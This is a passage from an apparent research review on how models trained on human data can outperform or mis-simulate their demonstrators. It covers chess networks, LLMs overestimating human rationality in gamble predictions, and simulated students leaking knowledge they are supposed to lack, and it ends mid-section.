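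Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on a reading-comprehension test. This is weaker evidence because they had no scores for the people who wrote the training text, so they could not compare the models with the best demonstrator.

The idea came from Maia. In a shorter account, also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) write that the Maia network trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at around 1500. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, who developed Maia, had noticed this too. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, they compare playing against that network to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. They also report that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder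 more than 25% of the time, so the committee makes some of these blunders too.

### Why the gain disappeared at 1500

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed because its data were less diverse. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. If so, 2000-rated players are better mostly because they know things that 1500-rated players as a group don't, and a vote among 1500-rated players can't supply that knowledge.

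To test this, they took a million games from each dataset and found the positions that occurred more than 100 times. For each position, they calculated the entropy of the players' moves, which is high when players choose many different moves about equally often, and divided it by the maximum possible for that number of legal moves. Average entropy was highest in the data for ChessFormer 1000, lower for 1300 and lowest for 1500, as they had predicted.

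This is weak support. Most positions after move 16 occur only once, so the test largely covers openings, where players may vary because several moves are good. Also, entropy measures how much players' choices vary, but the result of the vote depends on whether their errors coincide. If players choose a blunder 30% of the time, the best move 25%, and two other moves 25% and 20%, their choices have slightly higher entropy than in the 40-20-20-20 example, yet the blunder always wins the vote. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), a study of forecasts by groups of language models, uses a better definition, calling a crowd diverse if its members' errors are weakly correlated.

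Alternatively, networks of this kind may reach a limit near 1500 whatever games they learn from. The blogger jk_182 found something similar in *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance* (2024), which gave three Maia networks 20,552 chess puzzles. The networks trained on players rated around 1100, 1500 and 1900 earned puzzle ratings of 1411, 1434 and 1435 for finding the first move. Puzzle ratings aren't comparable with game ratings, but the networks' ratings differed by only 24 points even though the demonstrators' ratings differed by about 800.

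*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) reports matches that count against such a limit for ChessFormer. Badanin's chess network beat ChessFormer 1500 by the equivalent of 363 rating points and Karvonen's 16-layer network by 166. The two losing networks are the same size and both read games as text, but Karvonen's learned from stronger players. This suggests that a network of this size can be about 200 points stronger than ChessFormer 1500, unless differences in training account for the gap. The loss of diversity therefore remains a reasonable explanation, though nobody has measured directly whether the errors of 1500-rated players coincide more often.

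Badanin also took a network trained on many players and fine-tuned a separate copy on the games of each of 14 players. Thirteen of the copies lost no measurable strength. The copy fine-tuned on the grandmaster Nakamura's games predicted his moves better but played about 40 rating points worse, at 1850 against 1890. A drop in only one copy is little evidence that training on many players produces stronger play than fine-tuning on one.

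Adding different demonstrators can also make a model worse. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, used the nut-and-rod demonstrations on which Beliaev and colleagues had tested ILEED. Sets split evenly between experienced and inexperienced operators needed 13% more demonstrations than expected if each demonstration had kept the value it had within its own group. With 100 demonstrations and a generous time limit, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained only on inexperienced operators. With 40 demonstrations in total, even combining the two experienced operators gave worse results than training on one of them. One possible reason is that each operator has a workable method of placing the nut, but a policy fails if it switches between methods midway, which can happen when each action is decided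 by a separate vote.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform its demonstrators. One is voting, which the paper terms *skill denoising*. In *skill selection*, the model learns each topic mainly from the people who know it. In *skill generalization*, the model combines knowledge from several people to answer a question that none of them could answer.

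Abreu and colleagues tested all three with an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts such as who governs a city. Each simulated demonstrator had a private version of this world, with some facts correct and others altered, and wrote short paragraphs based on it. The researchers fine-tuned language models on these paragraphs, then prompted them to complete the true facts. Because the entities were fictional, they couldn't have appeared in the models' earlier training data.

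In the denoising setting, every demonstrator knew the same share of facts and made errors independently. With 100 demonstrators who were each correct on 20% of the facts, GPT-2 answered more than 80% correctly at zero temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators'. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 demonstrators give the correct answer and the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones, so the correct answer is the most common.

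The number of demonstrators matters because each one holds fixed false beliefs. A model can average out the random mistakes one person makes in a position, since they differ each time. But someone who believes a falsehood repeats it, so more text from that person only reinforces the error, and the model can average it out only with data from other people.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared independent and shared errors more directly, by training networks on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the probability a network gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. Copying the training frequencies would give a share of 50%. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million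 parameters reached 59.0%, while smaller networks didn't exceed 50%. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every network size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being shorter.

Krestnikov warns that comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution exaggerates a network's preference for the truth. With random errors, that comparison gives 77.6%, because it leaves out the probability of the other wrong solutions. A vote benefits when probability is split among many wrong solutions, so low temperature can favour the truth even if the network has no overall preference for it. This benefit disappears when the errors all follow one false rule, because their probability is no longer split. However, one of Krestnikov's single false rules still lost probability to the truth,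 so training can weaken some shared errors.

Selection avoids the need for a vote, because the demonstrators no longer face the same situations. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, and a test covers both fields equally. Each would score 60%. If both write equally often about both fields, sampling from a perfect imitator also scores 60%. If 90% of the text in each field comes from the person who knows it, the imitator scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, at a temperature of 1. For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of transcendence requires

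average over test questions of (reward of a − reward of b) × (share written by a − share written by b) > 0

People must tend to write more about what they know better, but this isn't sufficient, since one demonstrator could be better than the others at everything and write most of the text.

In the corresponding experiment, each demonstrator knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough demonstrators and they wrote mostly about their own areas, and it fell as they wrote more about other things. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the answer to misconceptions that non-experts share. But they describe altering each demonstrator's unknown facts at random, so the experiment doesn't show how well selection works when thousands of people repeat the same myth.

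Generalization was much harder. A question might ask which award a film's screenwriter had won, when one demonstrator knew who wrote the film and another knew which award the screenwriter had won. After training on 80,000 two-step facts that individual demonstrators knew, a larger model answered 34% of these questions correctly, while a simple guess based on common answers got 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%. Letting the model name the screenwriter before answering raised it above 60%, because each step then needed only what one demonstrator knew.

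### A player who resembles nobody in the data

A model that outperforms its demonstrators behaves differently from an especially good demonstrator. Suppose typical players choose the best move 90% of the time and make independent errors. Only about 1.5% of their 40-move games would be free of errors. A model trained on those games and sampled at near-zero temperature would always choose the players' most popular move, so here it would never make an error. But in positions where the most popular move is a blunder, the model would make it every time, even if many players would avoid it.

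Anyone using such a model to simulate people, such as a 1000-rated player, should sample at a temperature close to 1 and give the model enough information about the player that it doesn't draw each move from a different kind of person. Estimating the demonstrators' rationality from low-temperature output gives a β that is too high.

The mixture formula also implies that each demonstrator's weight in the prediction changes during a game. As the model plays without random errors, the game looks more and more like one between the stronger demonstrators, so their habits count for more in the next prediction. A bad opening would have the opposite effect, and a low temperature would then select the move that weak players favour. An expert label therefore affects how much weight each demonstrator gets, while temperature affects how strongly sampling favours the most likely move.

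The vote is also limited to moves that the model already considers likely after learning from the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues say their results show that errors were removed but give no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

### Checking in advance whether errors are shared

The most direct way to check whether the vote succeeds is to use situations that many demonstrators have faced and for which an expert or a program can identify the best action. The vote succeeds in a situation if more demonstrators chose the best action than made the most common error. Average accuracy can't replace this comparison, because it was 40% in both columns of the table above. The check needs a lot of data, since distinguishing a 40% share from a 30% share with reasonable confidence takes nearly 300 choices in the same situation.

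If situations rarely repeat, a developer can give a few dozen demonstrators the same set of test problems and measure how often two people who both got a problem wrong made the same error. If errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, this happens a third of the time. In the shared-blunder example, it happens 71% of the time. The problems should come from all parts of the task, including the late and unusual situations that a sample of chess openings would miss.

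A further check is to run a small pilot model at several temperatures and score each type of situation separately. If performance improves as the temperature falls, most errors in that type of situation are probably independent. If performance gets worse, the demonstrators probably share an error, which a good overall average can hide. The pilot should also be compared with a model trained only on the best demonstrator, since Guo and colleagues found that pooling demonstrators can perform worse than that.

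With language models, developers often hold the vote explicitly, by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Ma and Zhang (2026) did this in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, using 16 answers per question from each of three models on 150 competition-mathematics questions. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among them could have helped in the rest. This figure is worth measuring before building a better way of choosing.

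Asking the same model for eight more answers rarely changed the result. Having it write eight programs and running them worked better. Replacing the original answer only when at least six programs agreed corrected about 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Adding a second model's answers sometimes improved a weaker model's vote, but the combination never clearly beat the stronger model alone.

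Where the checks find an error that the demonstrators share, lowering the temperature will make the model repeat it more often. A developer can instead collect expert corrections for those situations, or compare demonstrators to separate good behaviour from bad, as Pan and colleagues do with the help of an expert's judgement.

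## Checking what language models assume about human rationality

Errors that most people share lead a vote to the wrong answer, but a model that predicts people has to account for them. Researchers use two tests to check whether language models account for these errors. In one, the model sees the options and predicts which one people will choose. In the other, it sees what someone chose and infers what that person wants. The model's answers in both tests depend on how rational it assumes people are, much as the Boltzmann formula's predictions depend on β.

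### A gamble that people often refuse

Gambles suit the first test because they have a simple standard of rational choice. A gamble's *expected value* is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, and the expected-value rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An illustrative trial in Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, offers either 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 points, so it is the better choice under the rule, but the participant in the example takes the certain 3 points.

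That isn't necessarily a mistake. If the participant values points by their square root, so that each extra point matters less, the certain option is worth 1.73 and the gamble only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. But one such curve can't explain all the choices people make about risk. Kahneman and Tversky described in 1979 how people avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, as buyers of lottery tickets do. Both tendencies reverse for losses.

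If the reward is simply the number of points, the Boltzmann formula can't predict that most people will take the certain 3. At every β greater than zero, it predicts that most people will choose the gamble described above (55% at β = 1).

### Predicting choices in 9,831 gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran the first test on choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 problems that each ask people to choose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers used the 9,831 problems in which all the probabilities were stated and participants received feedback.

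Five models predicted which option a person would choose, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. Claude 3 Opus only did the second, because of cost. The table gives the correlations of their predictions with people's actual choices and with the expected-value rule, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Model | With people, immediate | With people, step by step | With the rule, immediate | With the rule, step by step |
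|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's real choices correlated only 0.48 with the rule, compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o's predictions after reasoning. Those predictions differed from the rule in about 3% of problems. The figures for people imply that the researchers reduced people's answers to one choice per problem, presumably the majority's, and that this choice differed from the rule in about 26% of problems.

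GPT-4-Turbo's immediate predictions were wrong in a different way. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to them, and the best fit was a mixture in which the model mostly predicts roughly rational choices but sometimes ignores the probabilities altogether.

Correlation also doesn't show how overconfident the predictions were. The models partly predicted which gambles people prefer, but they greatly exaggerated how much people agree. If 60% of people choose an option and the model predicts that everyone will, the squared error is 0.16. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with people rose slightly, but its average squared error got worse, from 0.137 to 0.160. The reported correlations and errors imply that the share of people choosing an option had a standard deviation of roughly 0.22 across problems. Predicting 50% every time would therefore have given an error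 of about 0.05, which is lower than any model's.

Asking GPT-4-Turbo for the percentage of people who would choose each option reduced its error to 0.120, but its answers were still biased towards the rule, correlating 0.85 with it. Asking models to choose as if they were participants gave nearly the same result as asking for a prediction (0.93 for GPT-4o). Describing the person as a man or a woman of a given age made little difference. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices instead, the correlation with the rule fell from about 0.97 to 0.87, and the correlation with real human choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63. GPT-4o can evidently predict less rational behaviour, but doesn't do so by default for people.

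One of the paper's checks seems to contradict its main result. It lists GPT-4o's step-by-step correlation with the rule as about 0.54 at ordinary temperatures. Two of the listed values are identical to those for human choices, so this is probably a copying error.

Two details of the set-up may exaggerate the gap. The prompt told the models that the person chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to telling them to use the expected-value rule. The researchers report no test without that phrase. Participants also received a tenth of their winnings as a bonus but paid nothing if they lost. Suppose someone can take $1 for certain or an even chance of winning $20 or losing $30. Under the rule, they should take the dollar, because the gamble's expected value is −$5. But the gamble pays an average bonus of $1, compared with 10 cents for the certain dollar,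 so some choices that break the rule may be good ones.

### Inferring preferences from 47 choices

The second test uses an experiment by the psychologist Alan Jern and colleagues, in which participants saw 47 choices between bags of candy and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. Choosing a single black candy over a bag of four other candies is strong evidence that the chooser likes black candy, while choosing the only bag on offer is no evidence of a preference.

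The reasoning uses the Boltzmann formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. Suppose each candy is worth either 1 or 3 to the chooser, with equal probability, and β is 1. If the chooser takes a black candy over a red one, the probability that black is worth 3 rises from 50% to 69%. If they take it over a bag with two other candies, the probability rises to 78%, because they gave up more. If they choose at random, it stays at 50% in both cases.

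Liu and colleagues had the same five models compare all 1,081 pairs of observations, then turned the answers into a ranking. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated 0.97 with the human ranking and 0.95 with one calculated from a rational model like the one above. When it answered immediately, its correlation with the human ranking was 0.65. In a second version, where the chooser picked between sets of electric shocks, GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.87 with people's and at most 0.74 with the rational models', so it shared some of people's departures from those models.

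However, a ranking is only a rough measure of how rational a model assumes people are. In the candy example, the second choice is stronger evidence than the first at any β above zero. GPT-4o treats choices as evidence of preferences the way people do, but we can't tell from this test whether it assumes people choose almost perfectly or only somewhat better than at random.

### Why a poor predictor can agree with people

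GPT-4o can do badly on the first test and well on the second because the first compares it with what people do and the second with what people conclude about each other. People also assume others are more rational than they are. In Jern's experiment, people's rankings of the candy choices correlated 0.98 with the rational model. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to be closer to indifferent about risk than they are.

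This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict others' choices in the choices13k gambles, so nobody knows whether GPT-4o overestimates human rationality more than an ordinary person would. Choosing between candies also differs from choosing between gambles because it involves no probabilities, so assuming a rational chooser may be fairly accurate there.

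Human reviewers are therefore poor judges of simulated people. If they expect others to be rational, they will find an overly rational simulation believable. They can find the error only by comparing the simulation with records of what people actually chose.

### Where the assumption might come from

Liu and colleagues suggest that edited text is a cause, though they didn't test this. Revision removes mistakes and fallacies from blog posts, news articles and books, so a model trained on them may learn an inaccurate picture of how people behave. This would be the same coverage problem as with masters' chess games, where the blunders are missing.

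Edited text in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because changing only the prompt raised GPT-4o's correlation with the rule from 0.28 to 0.94. The immediate cause was the step-by-step reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning about a gamble tends to multiply payoffs by probabilities, then predict that a person would choose the option with the higher result.

Later training is another possible cause, because it rewards correct answers. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated between 0.86 and 1 with the expected-value rule, while those of the leading conversational models stayed below 0.5. People's choices correlated only 0.14 with the rule, probably because the gambles were ones on which people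 tend to depart from it. The conversational models' choices didn't match people's closely either. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the most human-like of the leading models, correlated only 0.42 with the human choices.

The most useful evidence about causes comes from two versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Both started from the same network, pretrained on the same text, but one was then trained as a reasoning model and the other as a conversational one. Ge and colleagues fitted a rationality parameter to each version's choices, with an upper limit of 1,000. The reasoning version reached the limit for both gains and losses, while the conversational version scored 215 for gains and 121 for losses. Ge and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the first stage of training after pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate written answers, because they found no systematic effect from the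 later stages.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, likewise found that turning on a model's "thinking" moved its choices towards the expected-value rule. They also tried to make models choose more like humans by prompting for emotions. Even mild fear made models refuse every gamble, a shift in the right direction but far too large.

More reasoning doesn't make every part of a model's behaviour more rational. In a gambling task from *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), two models chose far more consistently than people, yet all the models distorted probabilities more than people did.

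These newer studies measured what models choose for themselves, and none repeated Liu and colleagues' prediction test. The two tests gave almost the same result in 2024, but they could give different results now. A newer model might follow the expected-value rule itself and still correctly predict that people don't. PulseAugur's *LLM post-training reduces human-like behavior, study finds*, a machine-written summary, describes a more relevant study. Using a dataset called Psych-201, the study reportedly found that post-training makes models less like people, and that the effect is larger in newer generations. The summary gives no figures, so the finding needs to be checked against the study itself.

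Separating the causes would take two experiments. The first would run the prediction test on saved versions of an open model from each stage of training, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with and without the phrase about maximizing dollars. If later training causes the bias, the bias should grow from one stage to the next. If reasoning causes it, turning reasoning on should produce the bias within a single version.

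The second experiment would test the edited-text hypothesis. Researchers would train two models from scratch on equal amounts of text about the same topics, one on edited articles and the other on unedited posts and conversations, then give both the same later training. If the hypothesis is right, the model trained on unedited text should predict human errors better, even before the later training. Comparing existing models can't settle this because they differ in too many other ways.

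### Training on recorded human choices

Whatever the cause, an obvious remedy is to train on what people actually did. Binz and colleagues collected 160 psychology experiments into a dataset called Psych-101, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, including those in choices13k. They wrote out each participant's session as text, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict the responses, and named the result Centaur. Fine-tuning added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's, and they trained it only on errors in predicting people's responses, not the instructions.

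On participants whose data it had not seen, Centaur's average prediction penalty was 0.44 (in natural logarithms, not the bits used earlier). The original Llama scored 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models averaged 0.56. These penalties are roughly equivalent to giving the actual response probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which such a model was available. Other versions of Llama, fine-tuned to follow instructions or to reason, predicted people no better than the original, so Centaur's gain came from the human data and not from fine-tuning in general.

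Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. Its penalty was lower than Llama's on a familiar task with a new story (0.51 against 0.63), a choice between three slot machines (0.42 against 0.62), and logical reasoning, a subject they had deliberately left out (1.65 against 1.92). Centaur also did better in six further experiments, though one of those differences could easily be due to chance.

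Much of this advantage comes from seeing a participant's earlier choices. When Binz and colleagues made Centaur predict each choices13k answer separately, it only matched the specialised models, reaching about half of the estimated limit on how predictable the answers are. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat specialised models even without a task description, but did worse than them on some tasks without the choice history.

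*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested this further on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks when given only the sequence of a participant's choices. It beat them on all four when the instructions were removed or replaced by an order to always answer "J". It did best with the original instructions, so it was making some use of them.

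The critics conclude that Centaur doesn't understand the tasks. The test with the false order is weak evidence for this, because the recorded participants never received that order and didn't follow it, so a good predictor of their next choice should ignore it too. The result with bare choices is stronger evidence. Using a person's history is legitimate, since someone who keeps switching will probably switch again, but there is no history to use when a user wants to know how new people will respond to a new situation.

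Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it, and that the model behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition. These objections matter less to someone who only needs predictions, but a model without human limits can also predict badly. Science (2025) reported critics' examples of Centaur recalling too many digits and reacting at superhuman speed. Anyone using it to simulate a learner with limited memory would have to check whether it remembers more than a person could.

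### Checks before using a model to predict people

1. Decide whether the model should match what people do or what people expect of each other. An assistant interpreting a request may need the second. A forecast of how customers will respond to a price needs the first, and reviewers' opinions can't validate it.

2. Collect real choices from the population in question, and include plenty of cases where people usually depart from the best option. A model that assumes perfect rationality will look accurate wherever people happen to choose well. Psych-101 is no substitute for this step if the users are unlike its participants, who were mostly from Western, educated and industrialized societies.

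3. Ask for the percentage of people who would choose each option, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Remove any wording that tells the model what people are trying to maximize, and swap the order of the options. If the answers change a lot, the prompt is determining the prediction.

4. Compare the predictions with the best option and with people's choices, using the same measure for both. If people choose the better option 65% of the time and the model predicts 95%, its implied β is nearly five times too high. Include a forecaster that always says 50%, since a model can have a respectable correlation and still lose to it.

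5. Change the decision itself, for example by altering a probability or a payoff, and collect new human answers. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses this approach with the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value although people will pay only a limited amount to play. A model can give a human-looking answer to the standard version and still respond to changes in ways that people don't.

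6. If the model is too rational, compare it with one fine-tuned on human choices and with a simple psychological model fitted to the same data. Test them on new tasks as well as new people. Then delete the task description, and separately the person's earlier choices. A model that barely notices the missing description is predicting habits, and its forecasts for a new task deserve little trust.

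## Making language models simulate less skilled people

Teacher trainers and developers of tutoring software would like to practise on simulated students, because real ones are expensive to recruit and can be harmed by a bad lesson. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) describes a simulated third-grader called Raphael, who has not learned to borrow in subtraction. He takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so his answer to 325 − 74 is 351 instead of 251. This method gives him the right answer to 325 − 14, and he has memorised facts such as 18 − 9 = 9. A model playing Raphael should therefore get some problems right and make this particular error on the others. An unrelated wrong answer, such as 240 for 325 − 74, would give a trainee teacher no misconception to diagnose.

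In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term *competence paradox* for the difficulty of getting a model trained to be broadly capable to act like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge keeps shaping its answers when it plays a beginner. A good simulator, in their account, applies the assigned misconception wherever it is relevant, keeps to it across reworded problems and long conversations, and otherwise performs at the student's level. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Retained knowledge need not ruin a simulation if it stays out of the answers. The chess model Maia-2, for example, predicts beginners' blunders while still representing which pieces are under attack.

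### Competence leakage in conversations with teachers

Xu and colleagues use the term *competence leakage* for knowledge or reasoning that the assigned student shouldn't have. One kind is *knowledge leakage*. In one conversation, a teacher asked Raphael, a simulated student who is supposed to always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325. The simulator gave the correct answer, 295. A reply that fits the profile is "Let me write it down. 315 apples." In *metacognition leakage*, the simulated student recognises a misconception he isn't supposed to notice, or learns something the profile says he won't learn. Raphael would show this if he explained that his mistake was always subtracting the smaller digit.

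Xu and colleagues studied 3,339 simulated-student utterances from 130 conversations with human teachers. Besides Raphael, the students were a first-grader who adds by drawing circles and counting on, and a fifth-grader who thinks he must test every property of a mystery powder to identify it. Human annotators had already marked the utterances that violated a student's profile. Four language models then sorted these violations into types. At least three of the four agreed in 78% of cases, and the researchers sorted the rest by hand. A human check of 30 agreed cases matched the models' label 93% of the time.

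| | Adding, grade 1 | Subtraction, grade 3 | Mystery powder, grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterances | 958 | 1,768 | 613 |
| Violations of the profile | 181 | 251 | 56 |
| Share with knowledge leakage | 36.5% | 66.9% | 55.4% |
| Share with metacognition leakage | 7.7% | 12.4% | 10.7% |

The violations make up about 15% of all utterances, but the researchers included only conversations with at least one violation, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Leakage was clearly the main kind of violation in the subtraction and powder exercises. In the adding exercise it accounted for at most 44% of violations, and the rest were other departures from the student's profile, such as failing at something the student was supposed to know.

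To find out what makes leakage recur, the researchers took leaks from the subtraction and powder exercises and asked five model configurations the same teacher's question, three times each. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original leaks, broke the profile again in 61.7% of subtraction trials when given only the question. The rate was 90.0% when the system prompt contained the earlier conversation, 88.3% when the researchers replayed that conversation turn by turn, and 70.0% when the model generated its own side of it afresh. For the powder exercise, the rates in the same order were 21.6%, 47.1%, 37.3% and 33.3%.

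Part of this increase may come from how the researchers chose the cases. GPT-5.3-chat had failed in those conversations, so replaying them was likely to look worse than asking the question alone. But most of the other configurations showed a similar pattern, and the researchers had not selected cases where those configurations failed. Xu and colleagues suggest that a conversation makes the model choose between keeping the misconception and responding to the teacher. Another possible reason, based on the mixture formula, is that if Raphael has already given a correct answer, the conversation is evidence of a more competent student, and a good predictor should continue as that student would. That would explain why replayed conversations produced more leaks than fresh ones, though the study didn't isolate this effect.

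More capable models generally leaked less. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort reduced leakage slightly on isolated questions but increased it slightly in conversations. Extra reasoning therefore didn't solve the problem, just as it didn't stop models from overestimating human rationality. These small differences are uncertain because human reviewers agreed with the automatic judgements on only 81% of the roughly 200 replies they checked.

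### Students who improve whatever the teacher says

A simulator can begin with the right error and still be useless for practising teaching if any correction cures it. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested for this by giving simulated students three kinds of feedback on the same wrong answer. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. Their *Selective Flip Score* is

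SFS = F(targeted) − ½ × (F(misaligned) + F(generic))

where F is the share of cases in which the student switches to the correct answer. A student who improves only when the lesson fits would score close to 1, and one who improves regardless would score 0.

On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer 91% of the time after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. The much smaller Qwen3-4B switched 94%, 93% and 92% of the time, respectively, and scored 0.01. Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference. Yuan and colleagues warn that trainee teachers who practise on simulated students like these may learn that a simple hint is enough.

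The test is somewhat harsh, because the prompt gave the models the student's wrong answer without naming the misconception. A model can infer Raphael's method from the answer 351, but many wrong answers fit several misconceptions, and a model can't consistently simulate one it hasn't identified. Do and colleagues also fine-tuned models on artificial examples of students who changed their minds only for good reasons, which raised the score by as much as 0.56. GPT-4o-mini wrote those examples, so the gain is evidence that models can learn the researchers' rule. It doesn't show whether real students follow that rule, and some do correct themselves when told only that they are wrong.

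### Prompting with a role or profile

Role-play looked promising in early results. Salewski and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models impersonating children of different ages reproduced human-like stages of exploration in a game where they chose between slot machines. Models impersonating experts in a field also answered questions about it better than models impersonating people from other fields. GPTeach, also from 2023, let trainee teaching assistants practise on simulated programming students with a stated background, misconception and mood. Yuan and colleagues report that trainees got useful practice at handling social pressure, but that the simulated students sometimes solved the code too quickly.

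Giving a model a role can move its average behaviour in the right direction without helping it predict any particular person. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) added participants' ages, education, nationalities, diagnoses and questionnaire answers to transcripts of psychology experiments. This changed predictions of individual responses by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, which is almost nothing. The result was the same in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter.

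Models prompted to act as students also make different errors from real students. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models predict what middle-school students would say next in online mathematics tutoring. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 with a basic role-play prompt made the same error 2.2% of the time. Adding a personality profile or a similar student's conversation raised this to only about 3%. Even adding a summary of what the student did in that same conversation raised it to just 18.7%.

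The prompted models scored fairly well on predicting whether the student would be right, largely because they gave correct answers most of the time and correct answers were the most common kind in the data. The score could therefore mislead a developer. Comparing the model's solve rate with the students' on each skill would show whether the model was answering correctly too often.

### Specifying what the learner knows

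Yuan and colleagues want developers to state exactly what a simulated student can use at each moment, where its errors come from and how its knowledge changes. They propose five levels. At E0, developers specify none of this. The student has a fixed set of skills at E1, skills that change with the curriculum at E2 and an explicit set of misconceptions at E3. At E4, developers fit both the student's knowledge and its changes to records of real learners. MATHVC, one of their examples of E3, keeps a list of the quantities that each simulated classmate knows or misunderstands. A separate controller rejects or regenerates replies that mention anything else.

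*Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026) tested a simpler specification, a profile that marks each skill as retained or missing. Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o answered multiple-choice mathematics questions as students with every possible combination of retained and missing skills, from a set of three or four. The researchers measured the typical gap between the profile and the results, with a target of 1 for a retained skill and 0 for a missing one. Instructions alone or examples alone left a gap of 0.46 to 0.59, about the same as if a model had answered half the questions correctly regardless of the profile. Instructions and examples together reduced the gap to 0.08 for grade 4 and 0.12 for grade 5.

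However, zero accuracy on missing skills is a strange target for multiple-choice questions, because a student who lacked a skill and guessed among four options would be right 25% of the time. Claude's accuracy on missing skills was at most 7.6% in grade 4, which suggests that the model often worked out the right answer and avoided it. A consistent misconception could also produce such a low score if it led to a wrong option each time, but Apartsin and colleagues did not test which errors the models made. They also used standalone questions rather than a conversation. In conversation, Raphael still revealed knowledge he was supposed to lack, even though his profile was far more detailed.

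### Training on real student work

Scarlatos and colleagues also fine-tuned small Llama models on 1,147 of the tutoring conversations. These models matched the students' errors 5% to 8% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did without the summary. They also came closer to the students' style. Real students wrote about four words per message, one of the fine-tuned models wrote two, and GPT-4.1 with an example conversation wrote eleven.

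In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a separate simulator for each student. They first train a model with 4 billion parameters on the pooled records of 100 or 200 students, so that it learns common mistakes and how people revise their answers. They then train a copy of it on each student's records. The table compares these simulators with GPT-5.4, which received the student's profile in its prompt. Fidelity is how well a simulator matches what the student did, and responsiveness is how often the simulator reaches the correct answer after guidance from a tutor.

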